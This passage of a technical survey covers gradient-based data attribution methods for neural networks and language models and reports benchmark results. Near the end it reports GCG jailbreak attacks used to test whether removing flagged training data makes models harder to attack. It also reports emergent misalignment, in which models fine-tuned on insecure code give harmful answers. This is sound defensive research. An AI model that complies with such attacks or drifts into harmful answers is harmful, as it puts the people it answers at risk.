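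The results for images and text are much weaker, and Wei and colleagues concede that perhaps none of the methods really resembles further training there. On CIFAR-10, many of the omitted examples were helpful and very few were harmful. The distribution of GradCos scores is closer to this pattern than the distribution of GradDot scores, which may be why GradCos did better, but Wei and colleagues had not established the cause.

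On SST-2, nearly all the measured effects were close to zero. Two of the 50 omitted phrases, "a fresh infusion" and "outnumber the hits by three-to-one", had the largest effects for almost every test sentence. A model can therefore be most sensitive to the same few examples across different inputs, so GradDot may be right about sensitivity when it returns the same examples each time.

### Retraining from scratch

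For the two regression datasets, Wei and colleagues also retrained the networks from scratch without each chosen example. The scores from every gradient method, including the influence functions, were nearly uncorrelated with the results. On the same datasets, these scores had agreed well with the results of brief further training, so such agreement is little evidence that a method can predict the effects of retraining.

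For linear or logistic regression, the two questions normally have the same answer, because training reaches the same best parameters wherever it starts. Training a neural network can end at many different sets of parameters, and differences between runs can easily hide the effect of removing one example. The benchmark in *dattri* fits this account, since GradDot and GradCos predicted leave-one-out retraining better than chance for logistic regression but not for neural networks. Influence functions and TRAK also failed on the networks.

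Removing many examples at once has a larger effect, which is easier to detect. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses this. Park and colleagues drew 100 random halves of a training set, trained five models on each half, and averaged the five outputs for each test example. An attribution method's prediction for each half is the sum of its scores for the examples in that half. For each test example, the LDS is the rank correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 averaged outputs, and Park and colleagues averaged it over 2,000 test examples. A score of 0 means that the predictions don't help rank the halves by output, and 1 means that they rank them perfectly.

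They ran two gradient-similarity baselines, TracIn and gradient aggregated similarity (GAS). GAS is TracIn with a cosine in place of each dot product, so it stands in the same relation to GradCos as TracIn does to GradDot. It performed about the same as TracIn. The scores for TracIn and the other main methods were:

| Dataset | TracIn | Influence functions | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 (cats and dogs only) | 0.056 | not reported | 0.203 |
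| CIFAR-10 | 0.056 | 0.037 | 0.271 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.077 | 0.114 | 0.416 |
| ImageNet | 0.008 | 0.037 | 0.188 |

The methods didn't use the same number of models in every row. On ImageNet, for instance, TRAK used 100 models and TracIn used one. But on CIFAR-2 TracIn used 100 and TRAK only five, and TRAK scored 0.096 even with a single model. Park and colleagues found that adding checkpoints from the same training run did little for TracIn, so GradDot would probably have scored about the same as TracIn.

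Park and colleagues removed parts of TRAK one at a time on CIFAR-2, using a version that scored 0.499 when complete. Removing the inverse matrix lowered the score to 0.056. As the formulas above show, what remains is close to GradDot averaged over several models, so averaging does not make a raw dot product predict well, at least on this dataset. Removing the factor $1-p_{\text{train}}$, which gives more weight to examples that the model fits badly, lowered the score only to 0.391. Most of TRAK's advantage therefore depends on the inverse matrix, which corrects for what the training gradients have in common.

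Wei and colleagues found that single-model TRAK scores matched the effects of further training poorly on every dataset they tried, while GradDot scores often matched them well at first. They point out that TRAK normally averages over many models and that its inventors had tested it against retraining. A method's rank depends heavily on which change to the data it is supposed to predict.

In the later *dattri* benchmark's tests on neural networks, GradDot and GradCos did better than chance on LDS, and TRAK did much better than either. *ARIA* gives figures for one model from that benchmark, a transformer trained on piano music. TRAK with ten models scored 0.318, TracIn 0.149, GradCos 0.112 and GradDot 0.089. GradCos scored slightly higher than GradDot even though dividing by the gradients' lengths has no basis in the theory. This division may help by stopping a few long gradients from dominating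 the sums. *ARIA* also measured how much each method's scores for one piece resembled its scores for others. The average absolute correlation between pieces was 0.129 for GradDot and 0.123 for GradCos, but only 0.022 for TRAK.

Another way to test a score is to remove the examples that it ranks highest, which is closer to what someone cleaning a dataset would do. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, using a language model trained on passages that state facts. They removed each method's top-ranked passages, retrained the model, and measured how far its accuracy on those facts fell. A larger fall means that the method had found passages the model needed. The falls at the largest number of removals were:

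| Method | Usual gradients | Log-odds gradients |
|---|---|---|
| GradDot | 7% | 23% |
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

EK-FAC is an influence function that approximates the Hessian one layer at a time. The second column uses log-odds gradients for all three methods. For GradDot and EK-FAC, it also counts only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each passage. Yu and colleagues found that the choice of tokens changed the results by at most six percentage points in this experiment, so most of the improvement came from the gradients.

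The usual cross-entropy gradient includes the factor $1-p$, so tokens that the model already predicts confidently contribute almost nothing, and these can include the token that states the fact. Removing the factor helped TRAK here but hurt it in the CIFAR-2 experiment, perhaps because the data differ. An image has a single label, and removing an image that the model fits easily probably changes little. A passage has many tokens, and the factor gives more weight to those that the model predicts poorly, even if they are unrelated to the fact.

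## What do the scores pick up in language models?

A fine-tuning example for a language model is usually a prompt and an answer. Its loss is an average over the answer's tokens, so its gradient is the average of the tokens' gradients. Some tokens state a fact or a step of reasoning, while others only set the form of the answer, such as an option letter or a closing bracket. GradDot and GradCos compare these averages, so a high score doesn't show whether two examples share a subject or only a form.

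### Making the gradients small enough

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) report in *Select or Project?* that one gradient takes up 4.7 gigabytes for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, the gradients for the 988 examples in their experiment would fill 4.6 terabytes, and those for the 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular dataset for instruction tuning, would fill 4.4 petabytes.

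The usual remedy is random projection, which multiplies every gradient by the same matrix $R$ of random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The result is a much shorter vector of $d$ numbers:

$$p = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,R\,g$$

On average, the dot product of two projected gradients equals that of the original gradients. For two unrelated gradients projected to $d$ dimensions, the error in the cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.011 for 8,192 dimensions. A vector of that size takes 33 kilobytes, so all 988 vectors would take about 32 megabytes. Another way to reduce storage is to keep the gradients for only some of the model's weight matrices, though researchers have often chosen the matrices with little testing.

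It is also possible to compute the dot product without building either gradient. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, do this for layers that multiply their input by a weight matrix. If $a_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$, and $b_t$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output there, then

$$g\cdot g' = \sum_{t}\sum_{s}\,(a_t\cdot a'_s)\,(b_t\cdot b'_s)$$

For a linear layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients is the product found earlier for a linear classifier, summed over all pairs of tokens, one from each example. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the input and output-gradient vectors for a 100-token example hold 0.8 million numbers, while the layer's gradient holds 16.8 million. Beyond 2,048 tokens, the gradient is smaller.

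Hinterleitner and colleagues compared projecting with selecting on a retrieval test. They had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each example, then checked whether the paraphrase had a higher GradCos with its original than with any of four other examples that used similar words. GradCos on the full gradient succeeded 99.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a harder version, the fine-tuned model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt, and the success rate fell to 21.8%.

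The harder version is closer to ordinary use, since people usually want to explain text that the model wrote. Part of the fall may be unavoidable. When a model samples a token from its own probabilities, the loss gradient for that token averages to zero over the possible draws, so the gradient of a generated answer contains a lot of noise. The original example may also have had no effect on the new answer, in which case there is no influence to detect.

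They then built up a subset of the model's 113 weight matrices, each time adding the one that most improved retrieval. Accuracy on paraphrases peaked at 99.8% with less than 5% of the parameters. On generated answers, a small subset reached about 36%. They chose the matrices by accuracy on the retrieval test itself and report no check on fresh examples, so the 36% is probably an overestimate. Random projection to 1% of the original size reproduced the full gradient's scores on paraphrases almost exactly, but also preserved whatever was unhelpful in them. Selecting matrices took about 4 hours, while projection to 1% took about 158, or an estimated 53 with enough storage to reuse gradients.

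### Three practical tasks

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, tested attribution methods on finding unsafe training examples, tracing facts to their sources and choosing training data. They compared GradCos (which they call Grad Sim) and GradDot with influence methods, the cosine between the model's last hidden states, and BM25, a search formula that scores texts by the words they share.

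Jiao and colleagues also tested LESS, a method for choosing instruction-tuning data that Xia, Malladi and colleagues introduced in 2024. LESS is close to GradCos, but it first rescales the training gradients to reflect the Adam optimiser's updates and normally projects them too. It uses the cosine so that an answer's length doesn't affect the ranking through the gradient norm. The original method combines several checkpoints, but Jiao and colleagues used one.

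For the safety task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, then scored all of them against other unsafe examples. The result is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example ranks first and close to 0 for a random order. A harder version added safe lookalikes, such as refusals of harmful requests. For the fact task, they altered names in the supporting texts, for instance replacing Microsoft with Google, so that shared words would give less away. Recall is the share of supporting texts that a method places in its top 50. The results for Llama 3.2 1B were:

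| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples with safe lookalikes | Sources of facts (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDot | 0.550 | 0.302 | 0.465 |
| GradCos | 0.686 | 0.510 | 0.584 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 | 0.573 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 | 0.485 |
| DataInf | 0.552 | 0.304 | 0.475 |
| Cosine of hidden states | 0.759 | 0.597 | 0.552 |
| BM25 | not tested | not tested | 0.236 |

GradCos beat GradDot on both tasks for all three models tested. The gap on facts was widest for Llama 3.1 8B, where GradCos had a recall of 0.626 and GradDot had 0.226, which was below BM25 at 0.313. DataInf again scored almost the same as GradDot.

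Hidden-state similarity found unsafe examples better than GradCos on every model, scoring 0.989 to 0.567 on the 8B model without lookalikes. Adding lookalikes lowered the scores of both kinds of similarity, but WildGuard, a language model trained to classify harmful text, fell only from 0.827 to 0.817. On facts, GradCos was ahead of hidden-state similarity for the two smaller models and level with it for the largest.

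Jiao and colleagues tested GradCos, but not GradDot, for choosing training data. They used each method they compared to pick 100,000 of a million web documents, then briefly continued training a partly trained 1B model on them. Starting from the later of two checkpoints, the model averaged 50.26% accuracy on seven tests with documents chosen by GradCos, against 49.83% with random documents. It also averaged 50.26% with documents chosen by BM25, and 50.63% with those chosen by a classifier for educational value. They estimated that selecting with GradCos and then training took 11 times as much computation as training on random documents.

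The results were worse for fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples chosen from 200,000 Tulu 3 examples. The model scored lower with data chosen by GradCos than with random data on general knowledge (58.4 against 60.2) and school mathematics (57.8 against 59.6), and about the same on reasoning. In July 2026, DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* still ranked GradCos last of six methods for fine-tuning, but second in both pre-training tables.

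### Content or form?

If the scores don't distinguish safe lookalikes from unsafe examples, similarity of style may be outweighing differences in meaning. Xia and colleagues viewed LESS more favourably, writing that its signal "goes beyond surface form cues" and finds examples of the reasoning skills a task needs. Ordinary benchmarks can't show which explanation is right because subject and format tend to go together. Tests of factual knowledge, for instance, are often multiple-choice, so a score that matches format will appear to match knowledge.

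In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, a group at KAIST in South Korea separated form from content by rewriting the questions of five benchmarks in seven answer formats. The benchmarks covered trivia, reading comprehension, school mathematics, science and code. Two formats were binary (True/False and Yes/No), four offered a choice of options under different labels, and one asked for JSON, a structured data format. The group took 64 examples from each of the 35 resulting datasets. They left out the gradients of the model's input and output vocabulary tables so that shared answer tokens could not directly produce a match.

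To compare two datasets, they averaged the cosine over all pairs of examples, one from each. These averages need a correction because individual gradients are noisy. Even two examples from the same dataset may have a low cosine, and noisier datasets will seem less similar to everything. The group therefore divided by a measure of how consistent each dataset is:

$$\tilde c(A,B) = \frac{\bar c(A,B)}{\sqrt{\bar c(A,A)\;\bar c(B,B)}}$$

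Here $\bar c(A,A)$ is the average cosine between different examples within dataset $A$. Suppose the average cosines within two datasets are 0.09 and 0.04, and the average cosine between examples from different datasets is 0.024. If both datasets had the same shared direction, that last average would be only 0.06, the square root of 0.09 × 0.04. Dividing 0.024 by 0.06 gives a corrected alignment of 0.4. The correction assumes that each gradient is a direction shared by the whole dataset plus independent noise.

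Across eight models from four families, different benchmarks in the same class of format had a corrected alignment of about 0.4. The same benchmark in different classes of format had an alignment near zero, even though the questions were identical. The first alignment stayed higher than the second from early in pre-training until after instruction tuning. A possible reason is that tokens in answers of the same format have both similar layer inputs and similar output derivatives, which give their gradients a large dot product under the token formula above.

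These figures are averages over whole datasets, so they reflect what the datasets have in common and hide the details of individual examples. They are therefore compatible with the near-perfect retrieval of paraphrases, which share many details with the original text as well as its format. The fact-tracing results also suggest that content can determine the ranking when format varies little, since the candidate texts came from a single collection of facts.

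The KAIST group then examined the data that LESS had selected for three target benchmarks from a pool of 270,679 examples. In each case, the target's own answer format was over-represented:

| Target benchmark | Its answer format | Share of the pool | Over-representation in the selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | Option letter | 0.9% | 3.7 times |
| BBH (reasoning) | Chain of thought | 3.2% | 2.4 times |
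| TydiQA (questions in many languages) | Short answer | 25.1% | 1.9 times |

The ratios can make the effect look larger than it is. Option letters were so rare in the pool that even 3.7 times their share is only about 3% of the MMLU selection. The BBH ratio depends on what counts as a chain of thought, and a broader definition lowers it to 1.7. LESS clearly favors the target's format, but format alone can't explain most of what it selected for MMLU.

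*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* also notes that training on examples in a benchmark's format may improve scores on it, since a model that has to answer with a letter can benefit from practice at answering with letters. If so, GradDot would correctly predict that a training step on such an example lowers the test loss, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the example teaches the same subject as the test question. The study measured gradients and selections but did not train models on uniformly formatted data, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of LESS comes from format.

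### Removing data that weakens safety

Fine-tuning can make a model easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, even when the training data look harmless. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used gradient similarity to search all of Tulu 3 for the examples responsible. They computed gradients with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, using only its last four blocks of layers and compressing each weight matrix's gradient to 64 numbers. This took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They then scored each example by how closely its gradient aligned with those of 43,469 unsafe responses, which they had grouped into clusters.

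To check the scores, they removed the 20% of examples with the highest alignment and fine-tuned four larger models on the rest. They attacked each model with GCG, a method that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request, and measured how often the model complied. For comparison, they removed 20% at random or the 20% that a language model had judged least safe. The attack success rates, averaged over three training runs, were:

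| Model | All data | Random removal | Removal by judge | Removal by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline figure of 22% is the relative reduction for Qwen, whose attack success rate fell by 10.7 percentage points. Success rates also fell for all four models under a second attack, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns. On knowledge, mathematics and coding tests, the models mostly scored close to models trained on all the data. Removing more data did not always lower the success rate further. On Llama 3.2 1B, removing 40% brought the rate back up to 39%.

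This is stronger evidence than a retrieval benchmark, because the researchers changed the data, retrained and saw the predicted effect. It supports the ranking for a large group of examples but is weak evidence about any single one. The method also removed about 40% of the examples from two collections of safety training data, including plain refusals of harmful requests. DATE-LM's safe lookalikes had caused the same kind of confusion, but here the models still became harder to attack. In other collections, the removed examples more often contained failed attempts to run code or, in one collection, requests for simple Python functions. Reddy and colleagues call these patterns suggestive, because they did not test the effect of removing each kind separately.

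They also studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on insecure code can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. For each of two such models, they compared the gradients of the model's harmful answers with those of 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones. In a fine-tuned Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure for Qwen was 60.4%. Answer format is unlikely to explain the Mistral result, because the two sets of code look so alike.

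However, a gradient match can depend heavily on the model that computes it. Before fine-tuning on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% for Mistral and 55.2% for Qwen. Using the fine-tuned Qwen model to score the code against Mistral's harmful answers gave 24.7%, so the secure code usually ranked higher.

### Libraries for large models

Two recent libraries, Liu and colleagues' *dattri-LLM* and Bergson, from the research group EleutherAI, make the scores practical on large models. For each layer and operation, *dattri-LLM* estimates whether it is more efficient to build the gradients or work with their token vectors. Liu and colleagues used it to run GradDot on models with up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs. It was 1.4 to 8.9 times as fast as Bergson across the model sizes that both libraries could handle.

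*dattri-LLM* can also compute scores during training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on general instructions to improve its summaries of conversations. At each step, they computed GradDot between the examples in the current batch and a set of target examples, then dropped the lower-scoring half of the batch. The final perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts the target text, was 5.11 when they ranked examples separately for each layer and 6.31 when they used all the data. GradDot suits this task because the goal is to find examples that will help at the next step.

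Bergson is better suited to running many queries on one dataset. It can project gradients and store them on disk for later searches, or process the training data in a single pass and keep only the scores (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026, *Bergson*). For a model fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, Bergson collects gradients only for the added matrices. It can also scale the stored gradients to length one, so that searches use GradCos. According to EleutherAI's *Bergson Documentation*, users can also collect gradients during training and keep them separated by layer.

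The October 2026 package page for EleutherAI's *Bergson* includes a retraining test on GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. GradCos had an LDS of 0.156, compared with 0.220 for BM25 (a simple search for shared words), 0.454 for EK-FAC and 0.931 for MAGIC, which differentiates through the whole training run. EleutherAI also removed each method's top 1% of training data and retrained. Relative to random removal, the loss on the text under study rose by 0.021 for GradCos and 0.062 for BM25. A larger rise means the removed data mattered more, and GradCos had the smallest rise of the eleven methods listed.
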